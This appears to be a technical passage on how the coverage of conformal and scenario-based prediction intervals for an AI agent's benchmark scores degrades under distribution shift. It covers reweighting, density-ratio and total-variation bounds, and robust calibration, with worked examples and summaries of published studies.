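An evaluator may have to use a benchmark interval unchanged even though the deployment tasks differ from the benchmark. The interval then loses its 90% guarantee, but an evaluator who can bound the size of the shift can also bound the loss of coverage.

### Two bounds for any interval

Take any fixed interval, whether it comes from an interval predictor model or from conformal prediction, and let A be the event that a new score falls outside it. Write P(A) for the probability of a miss on benchmark tasks and Q(A) for the probability of a miss in deployment. Since no event's probability can differ by more than the total variation distance TV between P and Q,

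Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV.

P and Q are joint distributions of tasks and scores, so this bound holds under any shift, including a change to a stricter grader. Under covariate shift, TV is the total variation distance between the two task distributions.

The second bound uses covariate shift. Let m(x) be the probability of a miss on a task with features x, which is the same in the benchmark and in deployment. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of such tasks in each, and M is the largest density ratio q(x)/p(x), then

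Q(A) = Σ q(x) m(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) m(x) ≤ M × Σ p(x) m(x) = M × P(A).

For continuous features, integrals replace the sums. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, apply the same inequality to the scenario approach, where M is the largest ratio between two joint distributions. Under covariate shift, the evaluator can work out M from the tasks alone, without deployment scores.

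Both inequalities hold for the interval from each calibration set, so they also hold for the average coverage that conformal prediction guarantees.

### The agent's interval under the deployment mix

Suppose the agent's 90% interval misses 5% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, a smaller difference than the 2.5% and 40% in the earlier example. On the benchmark it misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% of tasks. In deployment it misses 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%, so its coverage is 75%.

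An evaluator who knows only the overall figure of 10% and the two mixes must use the bounds. Long tasks are four times as common in deployment and short tasks a quarter as common, so M = 4. The share of long tasks rises from 20% to 80%, so TV = 0.6.

| | Misses in deployment | Coverage in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 25% | 75% |
| Density ratio bound | at most 40% | at least 60% |
| Total variation bound | at most 70% | at least 30% |

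The bounds are lower than the actual coverage because they allow for the worst distribution of misses. The ratio bound is exact if all the misses fall on long tasks, because the interval then misses half of the long tasks and no short ones, giving a miss rate of 40% in deployment. Misses cannot reach the 70% that the TV bound allows under this shift, because they make up 10% of the benchmark and no kind of task becomes more than four times as frequent. They could reach 70% under a different shift with the same TV, if new tasks that the interval always misses replaced tasks it covers and made up 60% of deployment.

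The ratio bound is tighter whenever the benchmark miss rate is below TV/(M − 1), which is 20% here, and its advantage is greatest for intervals that rarely miss. The agent's band from the scenario approach contains all 500 benchmark scores, and its violation probability is below 1.7% with 99% confidence. With the same confidence, the ratio bound multiplies this by 4 to give about 7% in deployment, whereas the TV bound adds 0.6 to give about 62%. The narrower band that leaves out 45 tasks has an average violation probability of up to 9.6% on the benchmark, so its ratio bound for deployment is 38%.

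Heinlein and colleagues compared several distances on a set of 25 bell curves with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they chose the reference curve that minimized the largest distance to the 25. They then calculated how rare an event must be under the reference curve to guarantee that its probability is at most 1% under all 25. With the density ratio, whose maximum was 2.05, a probability of 0.49% was low enough. The total variation distance was 0.24, so even a probability of zero could not guarantee 1%.

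The ratio bound gives no guarantee if deployment includes a kind of task that the benchmark lacks, because M is then infinite. The evaluator can set such tasks aside and count them all as misses. If they make up 2% of deployment and the ratio for the rest is 4, a 10% miss rate on the benchmark implies a miss rate in deployment of at most 0.98 × 40% + 2%, or about 41%.

M also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the tasks. Suppose a tenth of the long benchmark tasks take a human more than eight hours, but half of the long deployment tasks do. These very long tasks make up 2% of the benchmark and 40% of deployment, a ratio of 20. The ratio of 4 for all long tasks is valid only if the interval misses the same share of them in the benchmark and in deployment, which isn't the case if very long tasks have larger errors.

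### Comparing errors instead of tasks

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, point out that a shift affects conformal coverage only through the distribution of errors. An evaluator can therefore replace the distance between the two sets of data with the distance between their errors, which is never larger and can be much smaller. For example, if the calibration prompts are in English and the deployment prompts are in French, the two sets are easy to tell apart, but coverage does not change if the agent makes the same errors in both languages.

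An interval f(x) ± q misses when the error exceeds q, so the change in coverage depends only on how often errors exceed that cutoff. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference, over all cutoffs, between the shares of benchmark and deployment errors above the cutoff. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses this distance to bound conformal coverage, and gives an example where the distance can establish 90% coverage in large samples but total variation cannot at any choice of α. For the agent, if errors in each group are spread evenly between zero and that group's maximum, the distance is about 0.16. The bound then guarantees at least 74% coverage, one point below the actual figure.

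These sharper bounds require either scores from deployment or, under covariate shift, the benchmark errors for each kind of task. For classifiers, Correia and Louizos also derive a bound without deployment labels, using the smallest and largest errors that any label could produce, but it can be loose. It would be nearly useless for the agent, because if f predicts 0.6, the error on an unscored task could be anything from 0 to 0.6.

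### When the benchmark's own tasks differ from one another

The bounds so far treat the benchmark as a sample from one distribution. Designers often collect tasks over months or years, however, and the older ones may resemble deployment less. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derive a bound for this case that makes no assumption about how the data points depend on one another. Let R be the list of all n + 1 errors, including the new one, and let Rⁱ be the same list after the new data point and calibration point i trade places. For an ordinary conformal interval, the coverage lost is at most

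[TV(R, R¹) + … + TV(R, Rⁿ)] / (n + 1).

Little coverage is lost if swapping the new task with a typical calibration task would hardly change the distribution of the list.

If the data points are independent, each term is at most 2d_i − d_i², where d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of point i and that of the new point. For the agent, every d_i is 0.6 and every term is at most 0.84, so the bound on the loss is about 84 points. The direct bound is only 60 points because it is based on the distance between single data points, while the terms here measure the effect of a swap, which changes two places in the list. Barber and colleagues' result is more useful for a mixed benchmark. If 400 of the 500 tasks came from the deployment distribution and 100 older ones from a distribution at distance 0.6, the loss would be at most 100 × 0.84/501, or about 17 points.

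The interval can lose little coverage even when the data are far from exchangeable. In an example from Barber and colleagues, the probability of success alternates between slightly above and slightly below 50%. If the two values are 51% and 49%, a long enough series is easy to tell from an exchangeable one, but the bound limits the loss of coverage to 4 percentage points.

A shift can also raise coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most the same sum plus 1/(n + 1). The interval covers too few scores if they become more variable over time, and too many if they become less variable. The evaluator cannot know which will happen without further assumptions.

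### Changing the settings but not the tasks

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how much coverage is lost when the questions and the trained model stay the same and only the settings for running the model change. They tested eight small language models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Each of the 12 configurations combined one of three numerical precisions (16, 8 or 4 bits) with one of four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. A lower temperature concentrates the model's probability on its preferred answers.

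The interval here is a set of answers. Conformal prediction sets a cutoff on the model's probabilities so that the set contains the correct answer 90% of the time. Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed deployment at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, then calibrated the cutoff under each of the 12 configurations. The table shows coverage averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Same settings | Different settings, mean | Different settings, worst |
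|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 classes) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing actions on a phone) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The large loss on MMLU-Pro probably occurs because lowering the temperature makes less favoured answers less likely relative to the model's favourite. If the correct answer is a single token with half the favourite's probability at temperature 2, it has only a sixteenth of the favourite's probability at temperature 0.5. A cutoff calibrated at the higher temperature will then exclude many correct answers. Consistent with this, the average set for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro contained 6.2 answers with matched settings but only 2.3 with the worst mismatch.

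Mismatched settings did not always reduce coverage. On MobileActions, the average loss was less than half a percentage point. Coverage for Qwen2.5-7B was above the target on both MobileActions (93.9% on average) and DBPedia-14 (94.6%), but coverage for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B fell to 79.5% on DBPedia-14. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations that would predict the loss, and they offer no theory of when a change of settings will raise or lower coverage.

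Two comparisons were meant to separate the effect of temperature from that of precision. Mean coverage on MMLU-Pro under mismatch was 64.8% when deployment was fixed at temperature 0.5 (averaged over the three levels of precision) and 84.2% when it was fixed at 4 bits (averaged over the four temperatures). Low temperature in deployment therefore seems to be the main risk, but neither comparison isolates one effect, because the mismatched calibrations could differ from deployment in both temperature and precision.

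The audit also shows how the ratio bound can fail. The mix of questions never changed, so every density ratio between kinds of question was 1, and an evaluator who assumed covariate shift would have expected no loss of coverage. The total variation bound still holds if it includes the errors. Worst-case coverage on MMLU-Pro was 39 points lower than matched coverage, so the error distributions must have been at least 0.39 apart in total variation on average. A benchmark interval should therefore come with a record of the settings that produced it.

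### Moving a threshold to other tasks

Some users want a rule for which answers they can accept without checking, rather than an interval for every answer. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) tested such rules on seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. A verifier scores each written solution, for example from token probabilities or the model's internal activations, and the user accepts solutions that score above a threshold. Balaji used between 67 and 158 calibration problems to set the threshold so that, with 90% confidence, the share of wrong answers among accepted solutions should stay below a target.

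Balaji set the thresholds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the model's overall error rate there as the target for accepted solutions. Balaji then applied the same verifiers and thresholds to science questions, everyday knowledge, yes/no questions that need several steps, and logic puzzles. The error rate among accepted solutions exceeded the target in 40 of 72 combinations of model, benchmark and verifier, by up to 28 percentage points. All 40 were among the 45 combinations in which the model's overall error rate on the new task was above the target.

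The verifiers did little to filter out errors on the new tasks. In the median case, the error rate among accepted solutions was 94% of the rate among all solutions. The target was also lenient, since on GSM8K the user could meet it by accepting every solution. The good results on easier tasks are therefore weak evidence that the thresholds work. The 72 combinations are also not independent tests, because they share models and benchmarks.

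Generating n solutions and keeping the one with the highest verifier score also shifts the distribution. The chosen solution can be wrong only if at least one of the n is wrong, so selection multiplies the probability of an accepted error by at most n. The effect was much smaller in Balaji's tests with 32 solutions per problem. The error rate among accepted solutions rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target for one model and verifier, and barely changed for another, from 0.70 to 0.69.

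A low failure rate can hide these errors, because the procedure accepts nothing when the calibration data do not support any threshold, and that counts as a success. The guarantee allows failure in 10% of calibration draws, so if the procedure sets a threshold in only 10% of draws, every one of those thresholds could be too lenient without breaking the guarantee. In simulations without shift, the standard procedure failed in at most 0.3% of all draws, but in one setting it failed in 69% of the few draws that produced a threshold. Most of these failures were small, with median errors 4% to 12% above the target. When Balaji selected the best of several solutions, errors exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of runs, because the procedure accepted nothing in most runs.

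### Predicting success on single tasks

After a shift, the margin q still reflects benchmark errors, so coverage falls if f predicts deployment scores less well. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested how well predictors of a model's success carry over from one benchmark to another. For each of 41 language models, they trained 12 simple predictors on the model's results on part of MMLU-Pro, using only the text of each question as input.

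Even on other MMLU-Pro questions, most predictors performed about as well as guessing or always predicting the model's average. The best reached an AUROC of about 0.7. Given one question the model answers correctly and one it gets wrong, that predictor gives the first a higher chance of success about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured the largest share of questions a user could accept, guided by the predictor, while keeping the model's accuracy above 80%, 90% or 95%. Even on MMLU-Pro, this share fell sharply when the required accuracy rose from 80% to 90%. It was smaller still on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that the predictors had not seen, and different pairs of model and predictor did best there. The measure is optimistic because it sets each cutoff using the results on the test questions themselves. A user who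 applied a cutoff from MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard could do worse.

More data from other models does not seem to solve the problem. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, trained one predictor on the results of many language models, so that a new model had to be tested on only about 100 questions. On questions from the same distribution, this predictor did about as well as predictors trained on the new model's full results. On other distributions, all the predictors became much less accurate and no method was clearly best. These studies predict success or failure rather than rubric scores, so they do not directly measure the coverage of an interval like the agent's.

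### When the loss is small

Under covariate shift, the loss depends on two things: how much the shares of different kinds of task change, and how much the interval's miss rates differ between them. If p_g and q_g are the shares of group g in the benchmark and in deployment, and m_g is its miss rate, then

loss = Σ (q_g − p_g) m_g ≤ TV × (highest m_g − lowest m_g).

With two groups, the bound is exact when the group with the higher miss rate grows as a share of the total. For the agent, it gives 0.6 × (30% − 5%) = 15 points. The simpler total variation bound uses the largest possible difference between miss rates, 100 points. The rows of the next table differ only in their miss rates, and the interval has 90% coverage on the benchmark in every row.

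| Misses on short tasks | Misses on long tasks | Coverage in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 8.75% | 15% | 86.25% |
| 5% | 30% | 75% |
| 0% | 50% | 60% |

If the errors are similar in both groups, even a large change in the mix has little effect on coverage, even when the scores themselves are very different. The agent may average 0.7 on short tasks and 0.4 on long ones, but the interval keeps its 90% coverage if f predicts both averages correctly and the scores scatter equally around them. Coverage can fall even when the averages are equal if scores on long tasks vary more.

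The evaluator can use the benchmark scores to compare miss rates between groups, but the comparison is rough when a group is small. If the interval misses 30 of the 100 long tasks, the true miss rate on long tasks could plausibly be between 21% and 39%. If the miss rate on short tasks is 5%, coverage under the deployment mix could be between about 68% and 82%.

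## Reweighting benchmark results to match deployment

An evaluator who knows the mix of tasks in deployment can adjust benchmark results to match it by weighting each error by how common that kind of task is in deployment relative to the benchmark. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that this weighting restores the guarantee of conformal prediction, provided the shift is a covariate shift.

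### The weighted margin

Let w(x) be the density ratio for tasks with features x. Each calibration error gets the weight w(x_i), and the new task gets w(x_new). Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares:

p_i = w(x_i) / [w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x_new)].

The margin q is the smallest calibration error such that the errors at or below q have at least 1 − α of the total weight. With equal weights and α = 0.1, q is again the 451st smallest of 500 errors.

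The proof changes only the probabilities in the ranking argument. Suppose we know all 501 tasks and their errors, but not which task came from deployment. Under exchangeability, each task has probability 1/501 of being the deployment task. Under covariate shift, task i has probability p_i, because the probability is proportional to the task's density ratio. The deployment task's error therefore lies at or below the weighted 90% point with probability at least 90%. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, since any common factor cancels.

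Reweighting requires that the distribution of scores on a given task be the same in deployment as in the benchmark, and that every kind of deployment task have some chance of appearing in the benchmark. It cannot correct for a stricter grader or a change in sampling temperature, because either can change the scores on a given task.

For the agent, w is 0.25 for short tasks and 4 for long ones, so the 500 weights add up to 500. Suppose a margin of 0.25 misses 5% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, and the errors in each group are spread evenly upwards from zero. If the new task is long, the total weight is 504, and up to 50.4 of it may lie above the margin. The new task's weight of 4 counts towards that limit, so at most 11 long errors can lie above the margin. The margin is therefore the 89th smallest of the 100 long errors, or about 0.31. The wider interval misses almost no short tasks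 and about 12.5% of long ones, which restores coverage in deployment from 75% to 90%.

Weighting can also narrow an interval. As Angelopoulos and Bates point out, the margin shrinks when the shift makes easy tasks more common.

With only two kinds of task, the evaluator may not need weights, since ranking the errors separately for each kind works for any mix. Weighting is more useful when the features are continuous or numerous, because separate groups would be too small.

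### Effective sample size

The reweighted margin depends mostly on the 100 long tasks, so it is less stable than a margin based on 500 equal ones. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues adopt, puts the effective sample size at

n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

For the agent, the effective sample size is 500² / (400 × 0.0625 + 100 × 16), or about 154. Coverage from an unweighted calibration set of that size would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 500 tasks.

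Tibshirani and colleagues checked the rule on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five features each. In each of 5,000 trials, they calibrated on a quarter of the data and drew test points from a deliberately shifted distribution. Unweighted intervals covered 82.2% of these points on average, and intervals with the true weights covered 90.8%. Weighted coverage varied more from trial to trial, and its spread almost exactly matched that of unweighted coverage with n_eff calibration points.

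The two conditions trade off against each other, because adding features to x makes it more plausible that scores on a given kind of task stay the same but also makes the ratios more extreme. Suppose 90 of the 100 long tasks are coding and 10 are legal, while the long tasks in deployment are 25% coding and 75% legal. Long legal tasks then make up 2% of the benchmark and 60% of deployment, a ratio of 30. If nothing else changes, the effective sample size falls from 154 to about 27.

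### Too few tasks of one kind

Now suppose only 5 of the 500 benchmark tasks are long. The ratio for long tasks is 0.8/0.01 = 80, and the weights still add up to about 500. A new long task has 80/580 of the total weight, or about 14%. Since this is more than α = 10%, even a margin that includes all 500 errors covers only 86% of the weight, less than the 90% required. No finite margin is large enough, so the interval becomes the whole range from 0 to 1. This would happen for every long task, which is four out of five deployment tasks.

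The interval is still valid, and its width is appropriate given how little can be learned from five tasks. With this deployment mix, a 500-task benchmark needs at least eight long tasks to give a finite margin for a long task. With exactly eight, the margin is the largest error on those eight tasks.

More data from the wrong distribution does not correct for the shift, and it can make unweighted methods fail more often. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) simulated units with four pass/fail outcomes each, much like a rubric with four criteria, and shifted the mix towards hard units. With 10 calibration units and an effective sample size of about 7, the weighted method found no threshold it could certify at 95% credibility in 93% of trials, and it never exceeded the risk limit in the rest. One unweighted method certified a threshold and exceeded the limit in 28% of trials. With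 100 units, both unweighted methods exceeded the limit in almost every trial because their safety margin for small samples had shrunk. The weighted method now certified a threshold in every trial and exceeded the limit in just under 8% of them.

Capping the weights is one way to avoid unlimited intervals. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) studies this approach for ratios that have no upper limit. In the benchmark with five long tasks, a simple cap at 25 is just low enough to give a finite margin. But the capped weights correspond to a deployment with 56% long tasks instead of 80%. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.24, so the guarantee for the real deployment falls from 90% to about 66%.

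### Estimating the ratios

Evaluators seldom know the density ratios, but they can estimate them with the kind of classifier that detects a shift. If p̂(x) is the classifier's probability that a task comes from deployment, the estimated weight is

ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x)).

With 500 tasks from each source, 400 of the 500 long tasks come from deployment. A good classifier therefore gives a long task a 0.8 probability of coming from deployment, which makes its weight 0.8/0.2 = 4.

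In the aircraft noise test, weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave average coverage of 91.0%. The test was a favourable case because it had only five features and its shift had exactly the form logistic regression assumes. The random forests sometimes estimated a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probability to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of the resulting intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) also warns that ratio estimates become unstable when the two sets of tasks overlap little.

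Intervals with estimated weights have the full coverage guarantee for the task mix those weights describe. If the weights come from separate data, the loss of coverage on the true mix is at most the total variation distance between the two mixes. For example, an evaluator who estimates the share of long tasks at 70% when the true share is 80% loses at most 10 percentage points of coverage. With the errors assumed above, the actual loss is about 1.4 points.

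### Confidence in one calibration set

The weighted guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) aim for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which says that the miss rate is at most α, with confidence 1 − δ, for the calibration set an evaluator has.

Their method uses rejection sampling, keeping each calibration task with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest weight. For the agent, b = 4, so all the long tasks stay and each short task stays with probability 1/16. About 125 tasks remain, of which about 20% are short, and they behave like a random sample from deployment. The binomial tail then determines the margin. For 99% confidence in 90% coverage, at most 4 of the 125 errors may exceed the margin, compared with 34 of 500 without a shift. If the benchmark had only five long tasks, about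 six tasks would remain, far fewer than the 44 needed for any finite margin.

When the weights are estimates, Park and colleagues sort the tasks into bins by the classifier's output and compute a confidence interval for the weight in each bin. They then assume the worst case by giving each task that the prediction set misses the highest weight in its interval, and each task that it covers the lowest. The method requires the two distributions to be fairly smooth within each bin.

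The experiments applied the method to image classifiers, using 50,000 calibration images of drawings and graphics in 345 classes and 20,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. The target was a miss rate of at most 10%. Each cell gives the average miss rate, then the average number of labels in a prediction set.

| Deployment images | Unweighted | Weighted conformal, estimated weights | Park and colleagues |
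|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13 labels | 11.6%, 19 labels | 7.8%, 40 labels |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36 labels | 11.4%, 165 labels | 7.8%, 216 labels |
| Quick drawings | 6.9%, 6 labels | 9.7%, 4 labels | 6.7%, 6 labels |
| Distorted photographs | 12.7%, 9 labels | 11.1%, 67 labels | 6.1%, 36 labels |

In five of the nine shifts Park and colleagues tried, the sets from weighted conformal prediction missed the true label slightly more often than the 10% target. With so many calibration images, this is unlikely to be chance and is probably due to errors in the weights. Park and colleagues' own sets met the target in all nine shifts, but on infographics, where the classifier was wrong 71% of the time, they contained well over half of all the labels.

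### When nobody knows the shift

Without an assumption such as smoothness, no method can give a useful guarantee from estimated weights. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves this for continuous features and scores. If a method is PAC under every covariate shift, almost every possible score must lie in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − α − δ. With α = 10% and δ = 1%, an interval on the agent's scale would have an average width of at least 0.89.

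A method that is valid for every covariate shift must include every possible score in its prediction set. Suppose the agent always scores 0.07 at one in a million values of human time, scattered over the whole range, and deployment contains only tasks with those values. This is a covariate shift because scores at each exact value are the same in both settings. But the benchmark almost certainly contains no such task, and the deployment tasks look ordinary, so the prediction set must include 0.07. The same reasoning applies to every other score. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, similarly conclude that a useful finite-sample guarantee requires complete prior knowledge of either the shift or the distribution of scores given the features.

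The extreme case is far-fetched for real tasks, and it cannot arise if x records only whether a task is short or long. Both groups of statisticians respond by settling for a guarantee that holds approximately in large samples. They estimate the deployment miss rate for each candidate margin with two models: the weights ŵ(x), and a prediction m̂(x) of how likely a miss is on a task with features x. In simplified form, the estimate is

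average of m̂(x) over deployment tasks + average of ŵ(x) × (miss − m̂(x)) over benchmark tasks,

where "miss" is 1 if the interval misses the benchmark score and 0 otherwise. The evaluator then picks the smallest margin with an acceptable estimate.

This estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it is correct in large samples if either the weights or m̂ is correct. For example, the margin that misses 5% of short tasks and 30% of long ones misses 25% in deployment. If the weights are right but m̂ wrongly predicts 10% for every task, the first term is 10% and the second is 0.2 × (5% − 10%) + 0.8 × (30% − 10%) = 15%, for a total of 25%. If m̂ is right and the weights are wrong, the first term is already 25% and the second averages zero. If both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. With the same wrong m̂ and weights that describe an even mix of short and long tasks, the estimate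 is 17.5% instead of 25%.

### Weights in interval predictor models

No published interval predictor model seems to correct for covariate shift using density ratios. Lützow and colleagues state that the scenario guarantees for these models assume independent samples from a distribution that does not change over time.

*Importance sampling approach to chance-constrained DC optimal power flow* (2021) uses importance weights in a related problem, a scenario program for an electricity grid whose fluctuations follow a known normal distribution. It draws scenarios from a second distribution that excludes a region of uninformative cases, and still obtains a guarantee for the original distribution. Unlike an evaluator, who has to correct for an existing benchmark, the grid planner can choose where to sample.

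Reweighting is difficult partly because a band that must contain every score imposes constraints that either hold or do not, so there is nothing to weight. The averaging argument still applies. A new task can fall outside the agent's band only if it is one of the three support points of a joint fit. Under covariate shift, the probability of this is the three points' share of the total weight, which is at most 12/504, or 2.4%. This is no better than multiplying the unweighted bound of 0.6% by the largest ratio, 4.

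Rejection sampling helps more when the evaluator wants a narrower band. The 125 or so tasks that remain are independent draws from the deployment distribution, so scenario theory applies to them directly. Discarding nine of them in three rounds bounds the average miss rate in deployment at 12/126, or 9.5%, compared with the ratio bound of 38% for the band that leaves out 45 of the 500 tasks. However, this method fits the band to only a quarter of the data, and the evaluator has to know the ratios.

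### Weighting prompts by their meaning

Unlike human time, which is a single number, a prompt is a long text, and no one can estimate a density ratio over all possible texts. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt into 384 numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. They then use a classifier to estimate the ratios from these numbers.

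A new prompt can still have a far larger weight than any calibration prompt, which makes its prediction set include every answer. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the new prompt's weight with a fixed value λ, by default the largest weight in the calibration set.

They tested this on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, in a version with 17 subjects and six options per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models, with a 90% target. They report the results as charts:

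| | Unweighted | With embedding weights |
|---|---|---|
| Median coverage over subject pairs | Below 90% for several models | Higher than unweighted for all 16 models |
| Worst subject pairs | Well below 90% for every model | Fewer and smaller shortfalls |
| Average set size | Smaller | Modestly larger |

Coverage improved most where unweighted coverage was worst and hardly changed where it was already adequate. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method responds to the shift instead of enlarging every set. But part of the pattern is arithmetic, because coverage of 97% can rise by at most three percentage points. They also compared their method only with unweighted conformal prediction, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the weights from that of larger sets.

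Fixing λ means losing the exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a weighted version of the loss in Barber and colleagues' swapping bound, and this loss remains even when the weights are exactly right. For the agent, the bound is about 82%, but actual coverage would still be at least 90% because λ = 4 is never smaller than the new task's own weight.

The difference is greatest when the benchmark contains no long tasks. Weighted conformal prediction then gives a long task an interval that covers the whole scale. With a fixed λ, all 500 short tasks have a weight equal to λ, so the margin is the ordinary 451st smallest error. A user would get a narrow interval for an untested kind of task. Raising λ makes the sets more cautious, but when Lin and colleagues tried this, the sets grew quickly while coverage barely improved.

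### Known groups in unknown proportions

Sometimes the evaluator knows which groups of tasks exist but not how common each is in deployment. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to predict which group a task belongs to. If λ_k is the predicted probability of group k, n_k its number of calibration tasks and m_k(q) the number of those with an error of at most q, the margin is the smallest q for which

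λ₁ m₁(q)/(n₁ + 1) + … + λ_K m_K(q)/(n_K + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

One version computes the probabilities for each new task, and another averages them over a batch. If the average probabilities for the agent's deployment tasks are 20% short and 80% long, the margin is again the 89th smallest long error. A third version, for benchmarks without group labels, weights calibration examples by their similarity to the new example and discards the least similar. In tests on image classification and on detecting false answers from language models, Wang and colleagues report that their methods stayed close to the target where unweighted methods were sometimes above it and sometimes below.

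The batch version requires the classifier's predicted shares to be right on average in deployment. This is weaker than requiring it to be right about every task, but a classifier trained on the benchmark can still fail. Suppose half of all prompts give no clue about how long the task is. For those, the classifier predicts the benchmark's share of long tasks, 20%. The average predicted share of long tasks in deployment is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, and with the errors assumed above, coverage is about 84%.

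### Certifying a group or abstaining

A user may want a yes-or-no decision for each group instead of an interval, such as whether a classifier's positive predictive value (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) is high enough for legal tasks. *ShiftBench* (Salian, 2026) tests tools that either certify such a claim under covariate shift or abstain. Its protocol limits the chance of even one false certificate across all the groups.

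*ShiftBench* covers 9 methods on 38 real datasets. It recorded no false certificates in 19,600 trials where the true value was at the boundary of what a tool may certify. If the permitted error rate were 5% per trial, tools that erred at that rate would have produced about 980. This result suggests that the tools are very conservative, so they may also abstain in many cases where the claim is true.

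The audit also found that a test of positive predictive value may certify too readily if it directly uses the lower-bound formula from weighted conformal prediction. Positive predictive value is an average over a group, so the test needs a bound designed for averages.

Certificates may also require more data than is realistically available. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) examines certificates that a user can accept at least a minimum share of a model's answers while the error rate among those accepted stays below a limit. These certificates needed far more data when the weights were estimated than when the true weights were used. On the one real workload in the study, the procedure issued no certificate, even with a permitted error rate of 20%.

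## Widening the interval to cover every shift up to a stated size

Reweighting needs a density ratio for every kind of task, and it cannot correct for a change in how tasks are scored. An evaluator who lacks the ratios, or who expects such a change, can instead choose a measure of distance between distributions and set a radius, which is the largest shift the interval should cover. The evaluator then widens the margin until coverage is at least 90% for every deployment distribution within that radius of the benchmark.

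### Raising the calibration level

Let β be the share of benchmark errors that the margin covers, and let g(β) be the lowest coverage that any distribution within the radius can produce. The evaluator needs the smallest β for which g(β) is at least 0.9. With 500 calibration tasks, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is 501 × β rounded up.

The density ratio gives the simplest case. If no outcome becomes more than M times as frequent in deployment, misses become at most M times as frequent, so

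g(β) = 1 − M(1 − β).

For M = 4, the benchmark miss rate must be at most 2.5%. Since 501 × 0.975 ≈ 488.5, the margin is the 489th smallest error, which for the agent is about 0.31, the same as the reweighted margin for a long task. The two methods give different margins when the shift is harmless. If deployment had 95% short tasks, reweighting would narrow the margin to about 0.24, but an evaluator who knew only that no ratio exceeded 4 would still need 0.31.

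For a total variation radius r, coverage can fall by as much as r, so g(β) = β − r and the evaluator calibrates at 0.9 + r to keep 90% coverage. A radius of 0.05 requires calibrating at 95%, which means using the 476th smallest error. At a radius of 0.1, the level reaches 100% and the interval covers the whole scale. The agent's shift exceeds this limit whether it is measured between the task mixes (0.6) or between the errors (about 0.16).

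The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over deployment data, of the logarithm of the density ratio. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, solved the problem for a broad class of divergences that includes this one. Suppose coverage falls from β to z. The smallest divergence that can cause this comes from making every covered error less frequent by the same factor, z/β, and every missed error more frequent by the same factor, (1 − z)/(1 − β). Any unevenness within either group only adds to the divergence. The lowest coverage is therefore the smallest z that satisfies

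z ln(z/β) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ r.

With β = 0.9 and r = 0.05, this gives z = 0.793, so an unadjusted 90% interval can fall to about 79%. To compensate, the evaluator sets z = 0.9 and solves for β:

0.9 ln(0.9/β) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − β)) = 0.05.

The solution is β = 0.969, which makes the margin the 486th smallest error, or about 0.30 for the agent.

The raised level depends on α and the radius but not on the shape of the error distribution, so the method stays distribution-free, though it requires independent benchmark tasks. If the true shift is larger than the stated radius, coverage declines gradually. For example, an interval calibrated for a divergence of 0.05 still has at least 86% coverage at a divergence of 0.10.

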